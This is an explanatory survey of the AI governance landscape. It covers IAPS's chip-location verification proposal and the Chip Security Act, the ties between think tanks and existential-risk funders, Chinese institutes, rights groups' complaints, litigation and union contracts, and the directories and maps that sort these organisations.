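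IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024, recommended checking where a chip is by timing a message. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The method is imprecise, and a private line could fool a regulator that assumes ordinary internet speeds, but it is good enough to show that a chip is not in China. GPS would not work well because its signals barely reach inside data centres and anyone can fake them with about $200 of equipment.

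IAPS estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is far more than the first estimate but still small compared with the value of the smuggled chips.

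In March 2025 IAPS (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for the planned AI Action Plan. In May Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on controlled chips before export. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, another Washington security institute, the options included periodic check-ins with a server. The Action Plan, published in July, called for the government to explore location verification. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) claims some credit for these developments and says that the Chip Security Act incorporates its research.

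In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet asked a House committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking rules. Critics also called the bill's 180-day deadline unrealistic, saying that major changes to chip designs take two to three years. IAPS estimated that the change could take as little as six months. Transformer reported that James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute pointed to Nvidia documentation showing that the chips already contain the necessary encryption key. Others warned that tracked chips would push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

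The technical dispute now looks largely settled in IAPS's favour. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, and nobody had put anything in writing. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that some cloud providers outside the US would have to use its chip-tracking software.

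Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval the chip bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace, in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), that Trump would have to sign almost anything in it because he wants the military spending. The chip bill was not yet law, and it does not require IAPS's method. It would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. An earlier draft would have accepted inspections or company attestations.

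IAPS's claim that its research reached the bill is plausible, but the research was not the only thing that helped the bill. CNAS published a paper on smuggling jointly with IAPS, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the bill in March 2026. The final push came from the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections and from press reports linking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy, an allegation Beijing calls a smear. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful campaign to strip a different chip measure from the defence bill. IAPS contributed a cheap, specific design that was ready when Congress wanted one.

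### Think tanks or existential-risk groups?

IAPS's home page, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, describes it as "a nonpartisan think tank" on AI, national security and geopolitics. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of its funders, sees it a little differently and filed a grant to IAPS under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". IAPS's legal home is Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism.

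The boards of these institutes overlap. GovAI's board includes Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, and Helen Toner, who runs CSET. LawAI's board includes Jonas Freund of GovAI and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Trager also leads GovAI's international work, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. ITU thanks his Oxford team in the report for its advice. All of these institutes are think tanks by stated purpose, but several belong with the existential-risk groups when judged by their staff and funders.

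Critics say that such institutes use ordinary policy language to advance an unusual worldview. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress towards remote catastrophes and towards rules that would suit the leading AI companies. A second charge is that speakers use the goal of beating China, which nearly everyone in Washington shares, to sell particular policies. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen advises asking which policy a speaker is using that goal to sell. Justen, whose employer is funded by Coefficient Giving, notes that AI safety advocates use it to argue for strict export controls and the technology industry uses it to argue for selling more chips.

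IAPS argued in Washington for verifying the location of chips mainly as a way to stop smuggling. But the 2024 location paper also suggests that regulators could use location checks to find large clusters of chips that might be training AI models, and one day use the technology to slow down or lock chips remotely. These uses matter to people who want to control advanced AI in general, and they show why people are suspicious of the proposal. Nvidia has publicly opposed any "kill switch" in its products.

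IAPS has a reasonable defence. It published the wider uses, and the paper treats smuggling as a separate, easier problem worth solving on its own. The paper also states that the method would let owners prove roughly where their chips are and would not allow invasive monitoring. IAPS does not hide its concern with advanced AI, since the first sentence of its home page mentions superintelligence. Still, a legislator who hears only about smuggling would not learn of the other uses.

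In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommends policies that reduce AI risk and also serve another goal, such as preparing for cyberattacks on infrastructure. The second benefit must be genuine, and Whittlestone warns against introducing safety policies under false pretences. Chip tracking meets this standard, since chip smuggling is a real problem whatever one thinks about superintelligence. The standard leaves open how much an institute should volunteer about its other reasons.

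Institutes also cite their funding as evidence of their independence, but they disclose different amounts about it. CSET lists donors by size of gift, from Google.org at more than $1 million to Nvidia at less than $15,000. GovAI names its main funders. LawAI thanks foundations and individuals without naming any. IAPS names no donors on its funding page but refuses money from for-profit organisations, which answers the charge that it serves AI companies. Institutes with the same funders and overlapping boards may still share blind spots, so a legislator who hears GovAI, LawAI and IAPS agree is probably hearing fewer than three independent opinions.

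### Chinese institutions and the state

Independence means something different in China, where most research institutes belong to a ministry, a state university or a state academy. An organisation that wants non-profit status generally needs a government body to sponsor its registration. Campaigning publicly against government policy, as ControlAI does in Britain, is not a realistic option.

Concordia AI in Beijing is the closest Chinese counterpart to GovAI. It is a social enterprise that describes itself as independent of government, and it is best known abroad for its reports on the state of AI safety in China. In 2025, it and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. Concordia's independence seems to mean that it chooses its own subjects and partners within limits set by the authorities.

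The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has closer ties to the state. It opened in 2024 with the city government's support, under Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has also advised the UN on AI. Despite this official backing, Zeng speaks openly about AI's long-term dangers, including catastrophe. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in 2025, is a network of existing institutions, some of which answer to ministries. It deals with foreign safety institutes on China's behalf. That year, IAPS studied how the association manages domestic pressures and rising tension with other countries.

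Western institutes also have ties to the state, as RAND's government contracts show, but RAND can publish a report that embarrasses its clients, and another institute can criticise a law in the press. Chinese researchers mostly raise objections in private, through expert committees and comments on drafts. Foreign readers therefore see the advice officials accepted far more often than the advice they rejected.

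## Rights groups in their own documents

Rights groups brought the methods of their older causes to AI. They file complaints with regulators, take governments to court and write joint letters to legislators, and the unions among them bargain with employers. Unlike Chinese researchers, who raise most of their objections in private, rights groups publish theirs, often with an account of someone a particular system has harmed.

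| Root | Examples | What they brought to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Digital rights | Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ARTICLE 19 | Privacy and free-speech law, complaints, lawsuits |
| Algorithmic justice | AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | Research on bias, labour and corporate power |
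| Human and civil rights | Amnesty International | Campaigns against discrimination and state abuse |
| Consumers and children | Public Citizen, Common Sense Media, BEUC | Consumer law, product ratings |
| Labour | Writers Guild of America (WGA), SAG-AFTRA | Members, strikes, contracts |

EFF goes to court over surveillance and online speech. EPIC, in Washington, focuses on privacy. CDT advises legislators in Washington and Brussels. EDRi is a Brussels network of national groups, and AlgorithmWatch, in Berlin, investigates automated decisions. ARTICLE 19 takes its name from the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that protects free expression. Access Now gives activists technical help and small grants, and lobbies on their behalf.

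The algorithmic justice groups grew out of research. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, showed in a 2018 study with Timnit Gebru that commercial face-analysis software misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Gebru later founded DAIR after a dispute with Google over a paper on the risks of language models. Among the consumer groups, Common Sense Media rates apps and AI products for parents, BEUC represents national consumer organisations in Brussels, and Public Citizen has campaigned against corporate influence in Washington since 1971.

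### What they ask for

Many of these groups want governments to ban some uses of AI outright. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the London human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, separates harms that better design could reduce from harms that are inherent in a system's purpose. It reserves bans, or "red lines", for the second kind. Its examples are biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems built to manipulate people or exploit their weaknesses. Amnesty International's similar list (2024) also includes emotion recognition and the profiling of migrants. ARTICLE 19 (2024) explains that such uses very often do the most harm to groups that already face discrimination.

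Amnesty wanted its list of bans included in the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the first binding international agreement on the subject. Both the draft and the final text left each state to decide whether it needed any bans.

The groups also ask for ways to challenge decisions and limits on surveillance. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, an Access Now analyst called for binding international rules on surveillance technology and a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of the laws of war (Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026)). A month earlier, Access Now, Amnesty and more than 200 other organisations and individuals demanded an immediate end to the use of AI in the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

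Rights groups are also concerned about the power of a few companies, which AI Now and others want competition authorities to reduce. Corporate Europe Observatory & LobbyControl's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) argues that weaker privacy rules are a competition problem too, because they strengthen Google, Microsoft and Meta and make Europe more dependent on them.

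Most AI laws are risk-based. A company's duties depend on how dangerous its system is, and the company often makes the first assessment itself. Access Now argues on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that the EU should regulate "on the basis of rights, not risks", because companies have an interest in the result of the assessment. Under a rights-based law, a person could object to a system however low its maker rated the risk. Lawmakers in Europe and Brazil have nonetheless preferred the risk-based approach, which gives companies clearer instructions before anyone has been harmed.

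### Complaints to data-protection authorities

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a nonprofit complain to a regulator on behalf of an individual. The best-known user of this right is noyb, a Vienna group led by the lawyer Max Schrems. Its website lists 890 cases, 408 of them pending, which cover privacy in general and not only AI.

In May 2021 noyb, Privacy International, Greece's Homo Digitalis and Italy's Hermes Center filed complaints in five countries against Clearview AI, Fortune (2021) reported. Clearview copies photos of faces from the internet and sells a search tool, mainly to police, that takes a photo of a person and finds other pictures of them. The company claims to hold more than 60 billion photos.

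The French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total, and the Austrian authority found that it had acted illegally. The complaints did not prompt every case, since Italy was already investigating and nobody had filed one in the Netherlands. According to noyb, Clearview ignored the EU authorities, which found no way to enforce their fines and bans against a US company. Clearview contested only the British decision. noyb then filed a criminal complaint in Austria, because prosecutors can pursue managers personally and use EU-wide procedures against those who travel to Europe.

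Complaints have done more to change companies that want European customers. Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and within weeks OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to opt out of having their data used for training. But in March 2026 a Rome court annulled Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI, the only final GDPR penalty in Europe over ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). noyb filed a complaint in Austria about ChatGPT's accuracy in April 2024. By March 2026, no European regulator other than Italy's had published a final decision about the launch.

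Groups like noyb won a dispute over their role in bringing complaints. The Belgian authority had dismissed a complaint about cookie banners because noyb, rather than the person it represented, was clearly driving it. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national regulators, overturned the dismissal. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*, a law firm's note for businesses, calls the ruling unwelcome news for them.

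### One protester's case against the police

Strategic litigation means choosing a case whose result will affect many people besides the person who brings it. In March 2023 Vienna police photographed a man at a climate protest and used facial recognition to compare his picture with a database of more than 600,000 faces. They opened a criminal investigation and later dropped it. He learned of the search only when he used his legal right to see the data the police held on him. He contacted epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, which filed a complaint for him with the data-protection authority.

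The police relied on a law that permits them to compare identification data, which parliament had written with fingerprints in mind. According to epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, the complaint made two arguments from the EU directive on police data:

- National law must state the purposes of the processing and the kinds of data involved, and a general clause about identification data does not do this for faces.
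- Biometric data needs extra safeguards, including a right to have a human intervene, and these must be in the law itself. The police had offered only their internal procedures.

The authority accepted both arguments. epicenter.works concludes that every police face search since 2020 that relied on the same law was unlawful. That follows from the authority's reasoning, though the ruling concerned one man. The interior ministry says it will appeal, according to Voice of Vienna's *Austrian Police Face Backlash Over Illegal Facial Recognition*, and the decision is not yet final. Even if it is upheld, parliament could pass a law explicitly authorising facial recognition. The group would then have won clearer rules and safeguards, but not the ban that many rights groups want.

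Opposition parties had asked parliamentary questions about the technology for years without persuading the ministry. One complaint, on behalf of a client who had kept his paperwork, forced it to defend its legal position before an independent authority.

### Letters with hundreds of signatures

EU lawmaking has produced some of the largest coalition letters. In 2021 Access Now and over 110 other organisations published joint demands for the EU's AI Act, including a broad definition of AI and stronger protection of fundamental rights, according to Scoop's *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights*. The coalition later grew to about 150 organisations.

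It got part of what it wanted. The Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits some uses, lets anyone complain to a national authority and entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. But the Act is risk-based and has broad exceptions for defence, policing and migration, where these groups most wanted limits.

The groups soon had to defend even that, because at the end of 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU technology law. Under the AI Act, a company whose product falls within a listed high-risk area can declare the product not high-risk, but must then register it in a public database. The Commission proposed to drop this requirement, which would have left outsiders with no list of the companies that had exempted themselves. The package would also have made it easier to train AI on personal data, and extended lighter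 duties to firms with up to 750 employees.

In response, 470 organisations signed a joint letter. Many of them worked on labour or the environment, where the Commission was also cutting rules, so the figure doesn't measure how many European groups work on AI. The letter was probably most useful for showing legislators that the cuts had opponents well beyond digital rights.

The detailed work fell to a few specialists, who had to read 300 pages of technical proposals in a hurry. By March 2026 they had some reason for hope. *Standing up for safeguards* (2026), a European AI & Society Fund briefing for donors, expected the European Parliament to keep the registration duty in a looser form. Legislators were also pushing to ban sexual deepfakes made without consent, but the briefing attributes that to a scandal over images from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, rather than to the letter.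 The briefing also asks donors for more money, though it concedes that EU rules are complex and hard to comply with.

### Bargaining over synthetic actors

Unlike other rights groups, unions have members who can strike. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and their unions each negotiated a new four-year contract in 2026 without a strike.

The writers' contract keeps the 2023 protections and adds one about training data. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the union in writing. The union then has a right to discuss the licence if it asks, including payment for writers (WGA), but the contract does not guarantee payment. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456.

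Actors were more worried about synthetic performers, AI-generated characters such as Tilly Norwood that do not copy any one person. Before the talks, observers expected the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, to demand that a studio using a synthetic performer pay a union fund what an actor would have earned, so that the studio would save no wages. The studios would not accept this "Tilly tax". According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, they did not want a rule about something that was still hypothetical for them.

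The two sides settled on a procedure instead. Studios state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". A producer who wants one must notify the union, bargain with it and show that a digital copy of a real actor could not do the job. The actor would have to consent to such a copy and be paid for it. If the union and the producer cannot agree, the union may go to arbitration and claim more than lost wages. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month, long enough to disrupt a filming schedule.

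The contract does not define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland calls the uncertainty a deterrent, because a studio cannot predict what an arbitrator will decide. It also deters the union, which could lose an early case and set a bad precedent. Other terms are firmer. TheWrap reported that studios may not use an actor's digital replica to replace that actor during a strike, and that they need a business reason to scan anyone.

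More than 90% of those who voted approved the deal, but only about 19% of eligible members voted, according to AP (2026). Even so, the actors can contest a single use of AI within weeks, while the Vienna protester waited more than three years for a ruling. The protection doesn't extend beyond the contract, and most workers whose jobs AI may change have no union with comparable bargaining power.

### Why many of them distrust talk of extinction

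Many rights groups share the ethics researchers' complaint that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. Gebru and three co-writers raised it in response to the 2023 pause letter, pointing to worker exploitation and the concentration of power in a few companies. Global Partners Digital still makes a similar point, calling deepfakes and the manipulation of young users "not a distant risk but a present reality".

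Rights groups also object to how the meaning of "safety" has changed. Global Partners Digital's *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023) contrasts the UK's AI Safety Summit, where the word referred to advanced systems escaping human control, with bodies that used it to cover discrimination and surveillance. The older usage came from rules for online platforms. Human rights organisations found that few of them were included in the large new discussion of AI safety that governments had opened.

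Another worry is motive, since some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who build it. In 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a post saying that colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* asked whether this was a cry for help, a branding stunt or a marketing gimmick. That year Anthropic also gave $40 million to a political group that favours regulation. Not everyone on the left objects to such donations. Colin McGlynn of the progressive campaign group Demand Progress Action would prefer no such money in politics, but since it exists, he would rather some of it supported regulation.

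The distrust also comes partly from how these groups work. A data-protection complaint needs a person whose data was misused, and a union grievance needs a worker. Under human rights law, a court can decide whether a face search in Vienna was lawful, necessary and proportionate, but nobody has standing to complain about an extinction that has not happened. Rights groups are also uncomfortable with the solutions, since an international ban on superintelligence would require governments to monitor computing on a large scale, and these groups have spent decades trying to limit government monitoring.

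Existential-risk groups reply that a law that applies only after someone has been harmed cannot deal with a catastrophe, because afterwards there may be nobody to compensate. They also deny that their warnings serve the companies. ControlAI asks legislators to outlaw what the leading companies are trying to build, which would be an unlikely way to promote it, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was worrying about uncontrollable AI years before OpenAI existed. In response to the charge of distraction, they can point to the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which found no such effect on readers.

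The reply on motive is convincing for ControlAI but less so for the companies, whose warnings may be both sincere and useful to them. Rights groups' concern about distraction is mainly about ministers' time, summit agendas and foundation budgets, which the experiments did not measure. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 helps the existential-risk side most, because it was a present harm with an identifiable victim, and a rights group could take up the case without accepting any claim about extinction.

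Rights groups and existential-risk groups both ask for "red lines", but rights groups put a high priority on drawing them around police facial recognition, and existential-risk groups around loss of control. Their requests can still overlap. Global Partners Digital, a rights group, wants the UN's scientific panel to prioritise evidence on high-risk AI capabilities, and an existential-risk group could have made the same request.

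### Africa, Latin America and Asia

Rights groups in poorer countries often work where AI law is weak or absent, and where the government is the main user of the systems they worry about. Research ICT Africa, based in Cape Town, studies unequal access to digital technology and what it means for AI policy. Derechos Digitales, in Chile, examines how Latin American governments use AI in public services. EngageMedia works on digital rights in South-East Asia. The Internet Freedom Foundation in India maps the country's facial recognition projects and presses officials to disclose them.

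Much of the work is getting governments to disclose how they use AI. In 2024 Argentina's government created a security unit whose tasks include monitoring social media with AI. CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* quotes an Argentine consultant who says several organisations filed freedom-of-information requests about the unit and received no answer. In India, Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute found that officials call almost anything AI, including a thermal imaging system, so campaigners must first establish whether a system uses AI at all.

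Rights groups have had their clearest success in Brazil. The country's first AI bill imposed few duties and suited industry. Civil-society groups, many of them in the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, pushed for a stronger one, and legislators took up Bill 2338/2023, which, like the EU's AI Act, sets stricter rules for riskier systems. As of spring 2026 it was not yet law, and companies had increased their pressure on lawmakers. The groups changed the starting point of the debate, but the bill could still lose many of its provisions before it passes.

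These groups do not always want stronger regulation. When India ordered platforms to remove illegal deepfakes within three hours, digital rights groups objected that companies would delete lawful speech automatically to meet the deadline. Verma describes a choice between an authoritarian government with new powers over AI and a private sector with no limits, and calls it "a lose-lose situation for the citizens". European groups can usually ask for a regulator with less worry about what it will do to them.

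### How many can work on AI at all

CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil-society organisations based in Johannesburg, surveyed its members about AI and received 293 responses. It also interviewed seven experts and held a focus group with eight organisations, according to its *Introduction and Methodology*. About 50 respondents (17%) said their organisation tries to influence how people develop, use or regulate AI. Around a third would like to, and nearly half do no such work.

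These are civil-society groups of every kind, so the 17% does not describe digital rights specialists. CIVICUS gives no response rate, and organisations interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, so the true share among its members is probably lower. The third who want to take part but do not may be the more useful figure, because it suggests that lack of interest is not the main obstacle.

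Respondents named a lack of money and expertise first, and the two are connected because a group without money cannot hire a specialist. A Nigerian respondent said the country lacked local experts who could audit a facial recognition system for bias, which left campaigners unable to challenge its owners credibly. About 45% of respondents cited a lack of openness from the bodies that use AI, and 38% said developers were not open about how their systems work. A group in Afghanistan does no AI advocacy because of security concerns, and other groups fear losing their registration if they criticise police technology.

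Groups said that international meetings involved expensive travel, strict visa rules and discussions held in English, and that remote participation was either unavailable or useless on a poor connection. An organisation in South Sudan said that it was often excluded because it lacked connectivity and resources. Others said that even when they were invited, companies dominated the discussion. Short deadlines also limit participation. In 2023 the G7 published its principles for advanced AI three working days after the last deadline for comments, which left little time to read the comments.

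Verma also complains that in India, funders offer plenty of money for building an AI safety institute or working with the government on guardrails, but none for research on whether the police or the welfare system need AI in the first place. This is one person's experience, but it would help explain why so much advocacy is about using AI safely and so little is about refusing it.

European groups are better off, but they also lack technical staff. The EU's technology laws rely on civil society to investigate products and report violations. The European AI & Society Fund's *Closing the expertise gap*, a study by two funders that together support over 80 organisations, found that too few groups can do this. The funders point to research on sexualised Grok images and gender bias in Facebook job advertisements, both of which led regulators to act. They recommend that the EU use the fees and fines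 it collects from large platforms to pay for more such work.

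## Directories and staff counts

AI governance has no official register of organisations, so people who want to know who works on it have to compile their own lists. They start from their contacts, web searches or entries that organisations submit, and each compiler decides what counts as AI governance. The lists therefore include different organisations, and some common claims about what the field lacks depend on which list was used.

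### Lists from inside the AI safety community

Most early lists appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, and their compilers were describing their own community. Sam Clarke's *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (January 2022) orders the work by its distance from a final decision. Strategy researchers look for good high-level goals, tactics researchers turn goals into plans, and others write specific policies, advocate for them and carry them out. Clarke's list of places doing strategy research included think tanks (GovAI and CSET), companies (OpenAI and DeepMind) and a funder (Open Philanthropy), but no rights group. One reader doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation, though SB 53 has since done so.

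Clarke guessed that 60 people worked in the field. Later that year, the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* identified 229 people believed to be knowledgeable about the same subject, 107 of whom replied. People can know a subject without working on it, but a looser definition could make the field look almost four times as large, even within one small community.

The overviews from 2023 are mainly useful as history. *What is everyone doing in AI governance* divides nonprofits into major and less influential ones, based on the writer's personal impression. It lists the Existential Risk Observatory, which lobbies in the Netherlands, as major and PauseAI as less influential. It also lists the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce as a major nonprofit, although the taskforce was part of the government. The writer called the list flawed and invited corrections. *A summary of current work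 in AI governance* is by someone who had spent nine months learning about the field part-time, had not checked the descriptions with the organisations, and admitted a bias towards GovAI's work.

In March 2024, aigov.world presented such lists as an interactive map. The map used research by Damin Curtis, according to *Interactive AI Governance Map* (McDoodles, 2024), and anyone could suggest changes through a spreadsheet. Nonlinear, a nonprofit that works on preventing extinction, paid for the map and used the announcement to advertise its funding round. One of the first commenters said the map might soon need a section for grassroots advocacy.

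AISafety.com now has the most complete map of this community. The map replaced a 2023 version that Nonlinear also helped fund. *Map of AI Safety v2*, the launch announcement, describes 16 categories, from advocacy to video, and a "graveyard" for closed projects. By March 2026, about 60 entries were labelled governance or advocacy.

The map covers AI safety, so it reasonably leaves out EFF and the AI Now Institute. But of the three groups that sponsored SB 53, the best-known US law on catastrophic AI risk, it listed only the Secure AI Project and omitted Encode and Economic Security California Action.

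### Lists that start somewhere else

In *AI Civil Society Database*, Lucy Bernholz and Brenna Blake of Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab start from two hypotheses. One is that a small, closely connected group of people is behind hundreds of new organisations for "trustworthy" or "safe" AI. The other is that an unusual number of these organisations are hybrids, which operate under several names and legal forms but share founders, funders or employees.

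The compilers searched organisations' and funders' websites and news articles, mostly between July and November 2023, for organisations that claimed to develop or research tools to make AI safe, responsible, trustworthy or ethical. A column in the database records how they treated China, Russia, effective altruism and websites in other languages, which is more than most compilers explain. But they don't report with the database whether either hypothesis held, and anyone who wants to test the hypotheses must email for a copy of the database.

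The overlapping boards of GovAI, CSET and LawAI fit the first hypothesis, and the Center for AI Safety's separate political arm fits the second. But these examples all come from the part of the field that grew out of effective altruism. Rights groups such as EFF and noyb have separate histories and would count against the first hypothesis. The search terms probably missed many of these groups, because a group that sues the police over facial recognition does not claim to be building tools for trustworthy AI.

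Mapping AI's *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, still a test version in 2026, covers much more. Its twelve categories include chip makers, investors, journalists, unions and congressional offices, and it lists individuals as well as organisations. Mapping AI says that earlier maps covered either ideological camps or the safety community, and that nobody had shown where all the groups with a stake in AI stood on the main policy questions.

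Anyone can submit an entry to Mapping AI, whose team reviews it by hand and expands it with AI-assisted research. Mapping AI also scores people and organisations on their attitude to regulation, how soon they expect human-level AI and how dangerous they think AI is. The scores are averages that give more weight to what people submit about themselves. This weighting makes sense for an individual's private beliefs, but it also lets a company influence its own score on regulation, even though its lobbying may differ from its public position.

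According to Mapping AI's *About this project*, its five-member working group wants to use the map to build a coalition and a shared policy agenda before the 2028 presidential election, centred on who gets the economic benefits of AI. The members include an energy researcher, a political strategist who has worked in the White House, an economist and a housing expert. They are open about this aim, but people who dislike the agenda have less reason to send in an entry.

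Bloomberg Government is a news and data service for people who deal with the US government. Its *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026) introduces an "AI Influence Map" of the world's wealthiest companies, their lobbyists and the hundreds of millions of dollars they spend. A project editor and a lobbying reporter presented the findings, according to *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Forum lists seldom include any of these lobbyists.

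### Tribes and factions

Other writers sort the field by belief. Justen, who works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, wrote the guide to the "tribes" of AI for new reporters. Members of a tribe must see AI as more than a new product or a job, share core assumptions, feel some fellowship, and have common infrastructure such as events, funders or forums. Justen identifies an AI safety tribe, an ethics and bias tribe, and two rival tribes on the right: the Tech Right, which absorbed an earlier movement to accelerate AI, and Donald Trump's populist base.

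The test excludes some influential people. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, but nobody holds conferences or lobbies for that view, so Justen does not count it as a tribe. Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment would also fail the test, because their staff share an employer rather than a view of AI, so a guide to tribes contains little about think tanks.

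In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) identifies six groups: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. Gage, executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, updated the guide three days after the November 2026 midterm elections. Gage differs from Justen mainly on how to divide the left. Justen thinks the ethics camp has merged into a wider coalition that dislikes AI, and calls that coalition "Bluesky AI" after the social network where its members post. Gage separates AI Ethics from the AI Populists, who care more about who has power over AI than about what AI is.

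According to the September edition of Gage's *The AI Factions*, the populists treat surveillance, deepfakes and job losses both as real harms and as ways to recruit people to demands about concentrated wealth and power. Their main tool is the campaign to halt new data centres. Teachers' unions fund one of their political committees, so this faction includes some of the labour groups that older maps left out.

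Gage's guide relies heavily on campaign finance records and is most detailed on the factions that spend money in elections. Gage notes that AI Ethics has influence without any election spending and that the Pragmatists shape the text of bills rather than campaigns. Much of what think tanks and digital rights groups do would not appear in those records.

Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) similarly groups accelerationists with the tech right and lists the populist right separately. All three classifications divide the American right, and the vote against a moratorium on state AI laws supports that division.

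*AI discourse analyzed* sorts roughly 740 prominent Twitter accounts into five groups by clustering AI-written summaries of each account's views, drawn from about 400,000 tweets. Two of the clusters, a "Pragmatic Safety Establishment" and people who think an AI catastrophe is likely, resemble halves of Justen's safety tribe. Of the other three, one favours rapid progress, one favours open-source models and one doubts the current approach to AI. None of the five has a name that suggests civil rights or labour, perhaps because Justen's ethics camp has largely moved to Bluesky and would be under-represented in tweets.

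The same organisation can end up in very different places:

| Organisation | AISafety.com | Mapping AI | Justen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Governance, advocacy, conceptual research | AI safety and alignment | AI safety |
| Center for AI Safety | Empirical and conceptual research, advocacy | AI safety and alignment | AI safety |
| GovAI | Governance | Think tanks and policy organisations | Not placed |
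| AI Now Institute | Not listed | Ethics, bias and rights | Ethics and bias |
| EFF | Not listed | Ethics, bias and rights | Not placed |
| Anthropic | Capabilities and empirical research | Frontier labs | AI safety, with members divided over it |

Anthropic is the hardest to classify. Justen reports that people around MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky see it as hypocritical, while people around Coefficient Giving see it as the cautious company that might set a standard for others. Gage classifies its political spending as part of the AI Safety faction. Anyone studying who influences AI companies, though, has to count Anthropic as a target.

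Companies and coalitions can also span several factions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to the Tech Right's political network. Other OpenAI staff have given to a committee allied with the safety faction, and in September an OpenAI employee was the largest donor to the populists' Guardrails Alliance.

Gage describes a similar split among groups that want to protect children online. Encode wants companies to have a duty of care towards children and to check users' ages. EFF and CDT see age checks as an identity checkpoint on the internet, and CDT signed a letter against them with Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group. Unions are divided too, because construction unions want the jobs that data centres bring.

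The word "safety" adds to the confusion. Existential-risk groups and rights groups use it differently, and Gage also lists the protection of children and, for the Tech Right, rules that big companies use to keep out competitors. Anyone who searches for "AI safety organisations" already has one of these meanings in mind.

### Counting the staff

The most detailed headcount appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025. It lists 45 organisations that do non-technical AI safety work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, with a total of 489 full-time equivalent (FTE) staff. An earlier version of the post gave 49 organisations and 500 FTE, but the calculations here use the later figures. A separate list covers technical research.

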